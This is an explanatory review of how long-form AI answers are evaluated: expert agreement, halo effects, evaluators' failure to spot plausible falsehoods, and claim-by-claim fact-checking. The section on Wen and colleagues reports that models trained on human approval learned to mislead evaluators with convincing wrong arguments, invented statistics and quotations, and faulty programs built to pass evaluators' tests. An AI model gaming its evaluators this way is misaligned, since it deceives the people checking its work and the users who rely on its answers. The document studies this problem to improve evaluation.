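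Experts plausibly notice errors and omissions that other people miss. An expert on baldness could point out that two answers about its causes both left out genetics. But the study probably exaggerates the difference between the groups. The experts' form had prompts for comments on factual errors and on whether the answers covered every part of the question, but none for conciseness. Their explanations were also almost four times as long as the other group's, which left more room to mention accuracy. The two groups judged different questions, and a gap of 12 to 6 could easily be chance.

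The baldness example also shows that qualities can conflict. The expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it gave both a hormonal and an environmental cause, while the human answer gave only one theory. GPT-3's environmental cause was that the top of the head gets more sun, which is a doubtful explanation. A judge who put truthfulness first might have penalized the answer for that claim.

Xu and colleagues seem to go too far in rejecting overall scores, since two of their experts chose the same answer about 80% of the time. But an overall preference can be fairly consistent without showing which qualities produced it.

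### Whole systems and single qualities

Hwang and colleagues tested in March 2026 how far overall preferences can be used to check an automatic grader. The grader belongs to ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for systems that write research reports on computer science. It uses a language model to score each report on four qualities:

- **Answer recall** is the share of the necessary points that the report covers.
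- **Answer relevance** is the share of its paragraphs that address the question.
- **Citation precision** is the share of its citations that support the claims they are attached to.
- **Citation recall** is the share of its claims that the citations fully support.

Five experts, four with PhDs, began by ranking the reports overall. The grader's average score matched their preference on 51.6% of pairs, close to the 55.0% on which two experts agreed. Individual scores matched less often, from 34.5% for answer relevance to 47.3% for answer recall. A pair can end in a win, a loss or a tie, so random guessing would match the experts' preference roughly a third of the time.

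A low match could mean that the grader measures relevance badly, or that it measures relevance well but the experts cared more about other qualities. To find out, Hwang and colleagues asked experts about each quality. The experts ticked irrelevant passages, rated how fully the report covered what they expected, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims. Then they ranked the reports overall.

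The researchers did this twice. "Near-experts" judged benchmark questions they had chosen because they were close to their own field. "Deep experts" wrote questions on subjects they knew in depth, often from their own research. The table shows how often each of the grader's scores matched the experts' overall preference and how often it matched their judgment of the same quality.

| Grader's score | Near-experts, overall | Near-experts, same quality | Deep experts, overall | Deep experts, same quality |
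|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

The grader's recall score agreed fairly well with experts who were asked about coverage, but it would look useless if tested only against overall preferences. The gain is large for recall in both groups and for relevance among deep experts. The changes for citations are less certain because the near-experts judged only 60 pairs and the deep experts 75, so each figure has a margin of error of more than ten points either way.

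Agreement with the grader doesn't prove that either side was right. The experts' instructions reused text from the grader's prompt, which would bring the two sets of judgments closer even if the definitions were poor. Answering the extra questions first may also have influenced the experts' overall ranking. The grader's average score matched the near-experts' overall preferences on 65.0% of pairs, compared with 51.6% in the first task. The near-experts knew the subjects better, but they had also just spent over an hour thinking about the four qualities the grader scored.

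Hwang and colleagues found direct evidence that experts weigh qualities differently. They compared each expert's overall rankings with that person's own ratings of individual qualities. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's followed relevance and whether the citations supported the claims. Each expert judged at most 30 pairs this way, so these patterns are rough, but they fit the disagreements that Xu and colleagues saw.

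### Can overall preferences rank systems reliably?

If evaluators weigh qualities differently, averaging over many questions and people should cancel out some of their individual differences. This is why Hwang and colleagues recommend overall preferences for ranking whole systems. As evidence, they report that the grader and the experts agreed more on the order of the systems (a correlation of 0.40) than on individual reports (0.25). A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means the same order.

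This evidence is weak because it covers only six systems. The grader's and the experts' final rankings put 11 of the 15 pairs of systems in the same order, and two random rankings would agree at least that well about 14% of the time. Leaving out Elicit, whose reports may have suffered from the reformatting, raises the agreement to 9 of 10 pairs. But the grader had placed Elicit second and the experts fifth, so removing it was bound to improve the result. The general argument about averages supports the recommendation better, but averaging doesn't remove a preference that most evaluators share, such as a liking for long answers.

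Agreement between evaluators also depends on which systems they compare. Hwang and colleagues found that experts agreed on 73.1% of pairs when comparing the best and worst systems, but on 55.3% when comparing the two best. A low agreement rate may therefore mean that the systems are close in quality rather than that the evaluators are careless, and agreement rates from studies of different systems are hard to compare.

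### How much expertise do evaluators need?

For overall preferences, deep experts agreed with the grader on 57.3% of pairs and near-experts on 65.0%. Hwang and colleagues infer that a language model's judgments are closer to a general researcher's than to a specialist's. But with so few pairs, the gap could be due to chance. The two groups also judged answers to different questions, and a system called Falcon replaced Elicit in the deep experts' task.

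A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that expertise matters. Experts reviewed 151 passages whose relevance they and the grader had disagreed about, often with the grader's reasons in front of them. Near-experts and deep experts each stood by their original judgment only 15–17% of the time. Near-experts were more likely to adopt the grader's view, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective (p = 0.004). Nobody established whether the experts or the grader had been right, so the near-experts may have learned from the grader's explanation or deferred to a confident argument about a subject they knew less well.

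Hwang and colleagues advise matching the evaluators to the purpose of the study. Specialists are needed to check whether a report covers the important work in a field. People with general knowledge may be better for predicting what ordinary users will prefer, because a specialist may care about details whose absence most users would never notice.

Giving evaluators a good answer to compare against can partly make up for their limited expertise. For *LFQA-E*, a collection of 7,323 comparisons in English and Chinese, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) hired ten people who had studied the relevant subjects. For each question, the evaluator received an answer that experts had already checked for completeness and listed its key points. The evaluator then looked for those points in two other answers and chose the one that covered more of them, or called a tie. Each comparison took about seven minutes.

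Agreement between two evaluators' choices had a kappa of about 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three people with doctorates later followed the same procedure and matched the recorded verdicts 79.9% of the time on average, which is high for a task with three possible verdicts and deliberately similar answers. The clear procedure probably helped, but no one in the study gave an overall preference on the same pairs, so the results don't show how much.

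The procedure gives an answer no credit for a true and useful point that the checked answer lacks, even if a specialist would consider that point the best part. The evaluators also still gave a single verdict on accuracy and completeness together, so the verdict doesn't show which of the two decided the choice.

### Does dividing quality into parts work better?

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers did much worse when they scored documents part by part than when they compared whole documents. The researchers had an AI model write documents for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practicing attorneys then either scored single documents against a detailed checklist or chose the better of two.

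The choices closely matched the intended order, with an average correlation of 0.908 for each task. The checklist scores had a correlation of only 0.150, and checklist scoring took more than twice as long. One explanation is that a checklist misses qualities that experienced lawyers recognize but can't easily list in advance, such as persuasiveness.

This is a serious objection to replacing overall preferences with a sum of separate scores. But the attorneys using the checklist both scored parts of quality separately and saw only one document at a time, so some of the advantage of overall preferences may come from comparing documents. The researchers also created the intended quality levels by varying how they prompted the model. Attorneys whose checklist scores didn't recover those levels might still have caught a legal error that appeared at every level.

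Evaluators can also compare two answers on each quality separately. In *ASQA* (2022), an early study of long answers to ambiguous questions, blinded evaluators judged which of two answers was more comprehensive, which was more fluent and which made the better overall impression. Each quality had its own win rate, with a tie counting as half a point.

If Ana and Ben answered a separate question about each quality, both would choose A for truthfulness and B for informativeness and call correctness a tie, so their apparent disagreement would disappear. Readers could also weight the qualities themselves. A hospital might choose the system behind A, while someone looking for ideas to check later might choose the one behind B. If researchers also asked for an overall preference, they could estimate which qualities it tends to reflect.

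Separate questions take longer, however. Hwang and colleagues' experts needed about 90 minutes for three reports instead of 45 to 50. Separate questions also multiply the number of results, so a study of five answers and three qualities has 30 pairwise win rates and a greater risk of false positives. And asking about truthfulness separately doesn't help evaluators who can't tell whether a claim is true.

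### When one quality colors the others

Even when raters answer a separate question about each quality, a good or bad impression of one can influence their ratings of the others. This is called a halo effect. For example, someone who finds an answer very clear may also rate it as more accurate without checking any of its claims.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an experiment in which crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in texts such as news summaries and how-to guides. Some of the texts were responses to a different request, which made them obviously irrelevant but no less factual. The instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request, but they still marked the misplaced texts as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions. They did not mark these texts down for repetition or formatting, which are easier to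 see.

In the same study, other people rated the texts overall. Factual errors lowered those ratings much less than a refusal to answer did. The raters may have cared little about accuracy, or they may not have noticed the errors.

A correlation between ratings is weaker evidence of a halo effect than this experiment, because good writers often do several things well. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, therefore tries to remove the essays' real quality before measuring how closely a rater's scores for different traits move together. The result depended heavily on the calibration method, with the same human raters having halo scores of 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and 0.36 to 0.59 under another. Halo effect sizes from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

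The halo effect, in which an overall impression shapes judgments of individual qualities, does not always dominate. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), two evaluators compared mathematical proofs on five qualities. They regularly preferred one proof on some qualities and the other on the rest, even when they agreed about a particular quality.

Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, plenty of examples and evaluators who know the subject. Researchers can also have a different group rate each quality, so that nobody judges an answer's facts after praising its style. To check whether sources support an answer's claims, they can show evaluators one claim at a time. Hwang and colleagues had 15 researchers judge 80 single claims against excerpts from the cited sources, so the rest of the report had little chance to influence them. This method doesn't work for completeness or coherence,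 because evaluators have to read the whole answer to judge either one.

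## Can evaluators tell a true answer from a false one that reads well?

Evaluators often can't tell them apart. People miss many false statements in AI answers even when they can search the web, and specialists miss many in their own fields. Evaluators can't mark an answer down for an error they haven't noticed, so a false answer that reads well can win the comparison.

### Plausible, supported and true

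A statement is plausible to an evaluator if it fits what they already know, and supported if a source backs it. A plausible or supported statement can still be false. The invented story about Miami and the cotton ships is plausible to anyone who doesn't know Florida's history, but it has no source and is false. The WebGPT contractor's claim about comparisons going back "hundreds of centuries" has a source, but is implausible and almost certainly false. Some true statements seem implausible at first, such as that an LCD screen can use more power to show black than white.

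Liu and colleagues measured something close to plausibility. They told evaluators to check whether a text contradicted itself, logic or common sense, and to leave the mark blank if they didn't know enough to decide. This catches glaring errors. A model scored 0.645 for truthfulness when it answered without web pages, and 0.970 when WebGLM's search supplied them. But the method can't catch an error that sounds sensible to the evaluator. Evaluators probably also left the most blanks on specialized subjects, where such errors are hardest to spot.

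When evaluators compared WebGPT's answers with those of contractors, Nakano and colleagues asked them to judge whether claims were supported, not whether they were true. Evaluators who compared WebGPT's answers with Reddit answers judged accuracy, using a search engine to help. The researchers believe WebGPT invents fewer facts than GPT-3 did without a browser, but they did not test this directly because evaluators struggled to spot subtle inventions. WebGPT's remaining errors typically came from paraphrasing or combining its sources incorrectly. These errors are hard to spot because the source exists and is on the right subject, so a reader can find them only by carefully comparing the answer with the source's wording.

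A source can also support a claim that is false. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of AI search engines, estimates that AI wrote about one in five of the sources they cite. The estimate depends on a single detection tool, and a page written by AI may well be accurate. But if one system generates a false claim and another cites a page that repeats it, an evaluator who opens that page will find support for the claim.

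### WebGPT's score on a test of truth

WebGPT also tested its models on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions built around common misconceptions. The largest model's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, so about 25% were false and another 21% were true but uninformative.

When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, WebGPT replied that you can "make a wish come true by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues chose this example to show that WebGPT sometimes quotes highly unreliable sources. The answer has support from a web page but is false.

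The 54% is close to WebGPT's 56% win rate against the contractors only by coincidence. The 54% is the share of answers that met a fixed standard, while the 56% compares WebGPT with particular people and could have been the same if both sides had made twice as many false statements. The 25% of false answers doesn't carry over to ordinary questions either, because TruthfulQA's questions were selected as ones that some people get wrong.

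### One invented fact in every ten answers

Suppose a system beats the human answers 60% of the time, and one in ten of its answers contains a serious invented fact, such as a dose or a court ruling that doesn't exist. Suppose also that an answer always loses when the evaluator notices the invention, and otherwise wins at a rate w. If evaluators notice a share d of the inventions, the overall win rate is

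W = w(1 − 0.1d)

All the systems in this table have the same overall win rate:

| Answers with an invented fact | Inventions that evaluators notice | Win rate when evaluators notice none | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.0% | 60% |
| 1 in 10 | None | 60.0% | 60% |
| 1 in 10 | Half | 63.2% | 60% |
| 1 in 10 | All | 66.7% | 60% |

A reader who knows only the 60% win rate can't tell which row applies. Removing every invention would raise the system's win rate by less than seven points even if evaluators noticed them all, because nine-tenths of the comparisons would be unaffected. It wouldn't raise the win rate at all if evaluators noticed none of them.

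Inventions can even help a system win, because a precise figure or a vivid story may make an answer more appealing. If answers with inventions win 80% of the time and the rest win 57.8%, the overall rate is again 60%, but now reducing the inventions would probably lower it.

The win rate greatly understates how much the inventions matter to users. Someone who asks this system ten unrelated questions has a 65% chance of receiving at least one serious invention (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

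### How many false statements do people notice?

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 online workers checked sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and could research each one on the web. Their verdicts matched those of more careful raters 75.1% of the time across 1,918 sentences. The disagreements include both missed errors and false alarms, so this figure doesn't show how many false sentences the workers accepted as true.

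Taking the majority verdict from about 5.5 ratings per sentence raised accuracy to only 80.6%. If five people each had a 75% chance of being right and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. Many workers must therefore have misjudged the same sentences, unless the careful raters' own verdicts were wrong. Adding evaluators to a preference study likewise won't expose a falsehood that most of them believe.

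Specialists did badly on harder material. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each specialist proposed questions in a field where they had published as first author, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about checking. Among the claims, the team hid 143 whose accuracy it already knew, including 120 it had altered to contain errors typical of AI reports, such as a reversed cause and effect, a missing qualification or a finding credited to the wrong paper.

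The specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Someone who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, because 120 of the claims had been altered to introduce errors. The specialists missed at least 33 of those 120 (28%), and as many as 56 (47%) if they judged all the unaltered claims correctly, even though they knew there were hidden tests and needed to pass them to receive full payment.

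These tests were deliberately difficult, but evaluators in an ordinary preference study have less reason to be suspicious and usually have less time and knowledge.

### Do sources, expertise or more time help?

Sources can help if people use them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on incorrect answers when those came with sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Long answers usually consist largely of explanation, so people comparing them may be more inclined to trust incorrect ones.

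In a representative US survey of 1,503 people, reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), many respondents said they compared AI output with other online sources or checked it in some other way. Ding and colleagues observed less checking in their experiment. Only 42% of the participants who saw citations checked any of them during the whole experiment, even though hovering over one counted as checking. People may check more carefully when an answer affects their own life, but an evaluator's situation is closer to the experiment.

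The experiments by Jain and colleagues are the most informative about what kind of help works. The researchers had trained an AI checker that searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict with reasons. In one round, they showed different groups of workers different parts of its output, then compared the groups' accuracy on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was lowest.

Workers who saw only the search results and quotations judged 73.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 69.3% for workers without help. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Workers who also saw the checker's reasons and verdict reached 84–86% when the verdict was right, but did worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. Overall, they were not significantly more accurate than unaided workers. A quotation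 beside the claim therefore seems safer for an evaluator than a persuasive explanation of why the claim is true.

In a later round with the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice, but workers also spent more time per sentence, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. The average was about 2.4 minutes in the first round and 4.6 minutes in the later one, though the later figure includes some workers who had help. In the later round, the quotations no longer improved accuracy, and seeing the full output with its verdicts made workers less accurate.

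The specialists in the *DeepFact* study also improved when they had evidence to examine. After their first attempt, an AI agent checked the same claims, and the specialists reviewed its evidence wherever it disagreed with them. Their accuracy rose to about 80% after one such round and 90.9% after three, as the agents became stronger. In the first round, the agent wrongly contradicted a correct specialist on 23 hidden claims, and the specialists usually kept their answer, doing so on 19 of them. But when the specialist and the agent were both wrong, which happened on 16 claims, the error was never corrected.

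None of these studies had specialists and ordinary evaluators judge the same claims, so they don't show how much expertise helps on its own. But the difference between 60.8% and 90.9% suggests that expertise is most useful once someone has found the relevant evidence.

Even experts can miss false information if they don't check it. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counted papers at major computational linguistics conferences that cited nonexistent works. There were 20 in 2024 and 275 in 2025, all of which had passed expert review. Comparing titles with a database is enough to find such references, so the reviewers probably had the skill to recognize them but didn't look them up.

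### When the same preferences train and judge a system

A false answer can win a comparison because the evaluator happened to miss its error. The problem grows when developers train the system on people's preferences, because training rewards whatever evaluators like, including answers with errors they tend to miss.

The largest WebGPT model submitted the best of 64 drafts, as judged by a scoring model trained on about 16,000 human comparisons. This selection can greatly amplify a small bias. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an invented fact and scores follow a bell curve. If inventions don't affect the score, 10% of the selected answers will contain one. If an invention makes a draft sound better and raises its score by one standard deviation on average, the share rises to about 48%. If the scoring model penalizes inventions, the same selection makes the system more truthful.

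WebGPT's scoring model was trained on judgments from people who could check whether sources supported the answers, which should have discouraged made-up claims. But there was still an incentive to choose convincing sources over representative ones. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions, and expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. They suggested having models find evidence both for and against a claim. Jain and colleagues later tried a simple version, showing workers one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not, but this did not significantly change the workers' accuracy.

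WebGLM's scoring model was an even less direct measure of truth, because it was trained on the number of "thumbs-up" votes that answers had received on question-and-answer forums. In early tests it scored longer answers above better ones, so Liu and colleagues shortened the longest answers in its training data. Using the scoring model raised WebGLM's truthfulness score from 0.970 to 0.998, but the share of answers based entirely on their sources fell from 96.1% to 94.3%.

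An example that Liu and colleagues present as an improvement shows how an answer can become more polished without explaining more. The question is why soap washes off almost everything except its own fragrance. The answer chosen with the scoring model fluently describes how soap works, then says that fragrance remains because "fragrances are not dirt and are not removed by rinsing", which only restates the question.

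In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's judgment. RLHF trains a model to produce output that a scoring model predicts people will like. The tasks had known answers, so the researchers could compare what people approved with what was right.

In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could also see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, the model wrote a computer program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, which included running it on their own tests if they wished. Both tasks used 250 questions or problems, and people judged output from before and after the training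 without knowing which was which.

The reading task used two scoring models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. Programs earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs.

| | Reading, trained on judgments of arguments | Reading, trained on Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
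| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong output that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The training made people approve the output more often but barely made it more correct. In the first column, evaluators ended up making more errors than they would have by flipping a coin. They spent at least as much time on the trained models' output, so they had not become lazier.

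The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. Their arguments were more consistent, and their invented statistics and quotations were more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the few tests that students wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, its answers became more correct, and its mistakes misled people far less often. This is good evidence that rewarding approval caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

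The time limit probably made the effect larger. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The study didn't test whether more time would have reduced the effect. Its models were also small and are now obsolete. Still, its conditions resemble those of a public voting site, where people may spend a minute or so on two long answers.

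The results also show a limit of using new evaluators as a check. New evaluators can detect a system that has learned to exploit quirks of its scoring model, because they will dislike its answers and its win rate will fall. But if the system has learned to exploit weaknesses that most people share, new evaluators will have them too, and its win rate will rise just as it would if its answers had really improved. Only a separate check of the facts can distinguish these two cases.

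### Checking an answer claim by claim

The main remedy is to take answers apart and check each claim, without asking which answer is better. The AI checker built by Jain and colleagues and the reviews by Huang and colleagues suggest a procedure that a preference study could add:

1. Draw a random sample of answers, including human ones, and hide who wrote them.
2. Split each answer into claims that someone could verify. Keep the surrounding text, since a claim such as "it fell by half" means nothing without it.
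3. Open the cited source, find the relevant passage and record whether it supports the claim.
4. Search for independent evidence, especially newer or conflicting evidence.
5. Mark the claim as true, false or undecided, and save the evidence behind the verdict.
6. Have a second person review disputed verdicts.
7. Hide some claims already known to be true or false among the rest, to measure how often the checkers are wrong.
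8. Report both the share of claims that are false and the share of answers with at least one serious falsehood.

The two shares in the last step can give very different impressions of the same system. If each answer makes 20 claims and each claim has an independent 3% chance of being false, about 97% of claims are true, but about 46% of answers contain at least one false claim.

A moderate sample is enough to identify the system that makes something up in one in ten answers. If checkers find serious inventions in 20 of 200 answers, the estimated rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 6–14%. The planted falsehoods help correct for inventions the checkers missed. If checkers caught only 70% of the planted falsehoods, and real ones are equally hard to spot, the true number of affected answers is about 29.

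Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 hours of expert time to check 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim, including repeated reviews. At that pace, checking an answer with 20 claims takes over eight hours. They saved time by concentrating on important and risky claims, which is a sensible way to find serious errors, but the share of false claims in such a sample will probably be higher than in the whole report.

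### What claim-by-claim checking gets wrong

A checker can approve a false claim if the cited source is wrong, outdated or one-sided. Searching independently for other sources can help catch these errors, but many automatic methods compare each claim only with the cited page. These methods also leave claims without citations unchecked.

Omissions are harder to catch. Suppose an answer about a drug correctly describes its benefits and usual dose but doesn't mention that taking it with a common painkiller is dangerous. Every claim would pass a fact-check, yet the answer could hurt someone. To catch this, a specialist has to list the essential points before reading the answer. Fan and colleagues did something similar when they gave evaluators a checked answer to compare against.

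Splitting an answer into separate claims can also hide a false implication. "The town banned lorries in May" and "Accidents fell by a third in June" may both be true, but together they suggest that the ban reduced accidents, which nobody has established. Checkers therefore need to read the whole answer as well as the list of claims.

Automatic checkers reduce the cost of checking but make their own mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested several checkers on 621 claims from research reports. In this table, the third column shows the share of approved claims that were supported, and the fourth shows the share of supported claims that the checker approved.

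| Checker | Accuracy | Approvals that were right | Supported claims approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 87.9% | 91.9% |

Roughly 60% of the claims were supported, so a program that approved everything would have been more accurate than VeriScore and about as accurate as FIRE. VeriScore and FIRE look for short matching passages and often reject a claim when they find none, which makes a report look worse than it is. GPT-Researcher makes the opposite mistake and accepts almost anything on the right topic.

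DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them. Its lead is probably somewhat exaggerated, because experts had revised the test's answers using evidence from the checker's earlier runs. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such revisions can gradually tune a test to a checker's style, and they plan to have experts re-examine the test periodically.

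More recent checkers still raise many false alarms. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested an automatic checker in four set-ups and then audited the claims it flagged. Only 45–51% of the flagged claims were actually invented. The rest were checker errors, differences between sources, or mismatches between guideline versions. The best set-up caught 47 of 59 known cases.

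Even a fairly accurate checker can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 30 of 1,000 claims are false, and a checker catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging only 3% of the true ones. It will flag 24 false claims and 29 true ones, so more than half of its alarms will be mistaken. When errors are rare, someone has to review the flagged claims before anyone publishes an error rate.

Jain and colleagues used people's verdicts only for the 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, on which their AI checker was least confident. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, and the majority verdict of unaided workers was right on 71.3%. Using people's verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when people could see the AI's quotations. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain,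 so the gain might be smaller on a new set.
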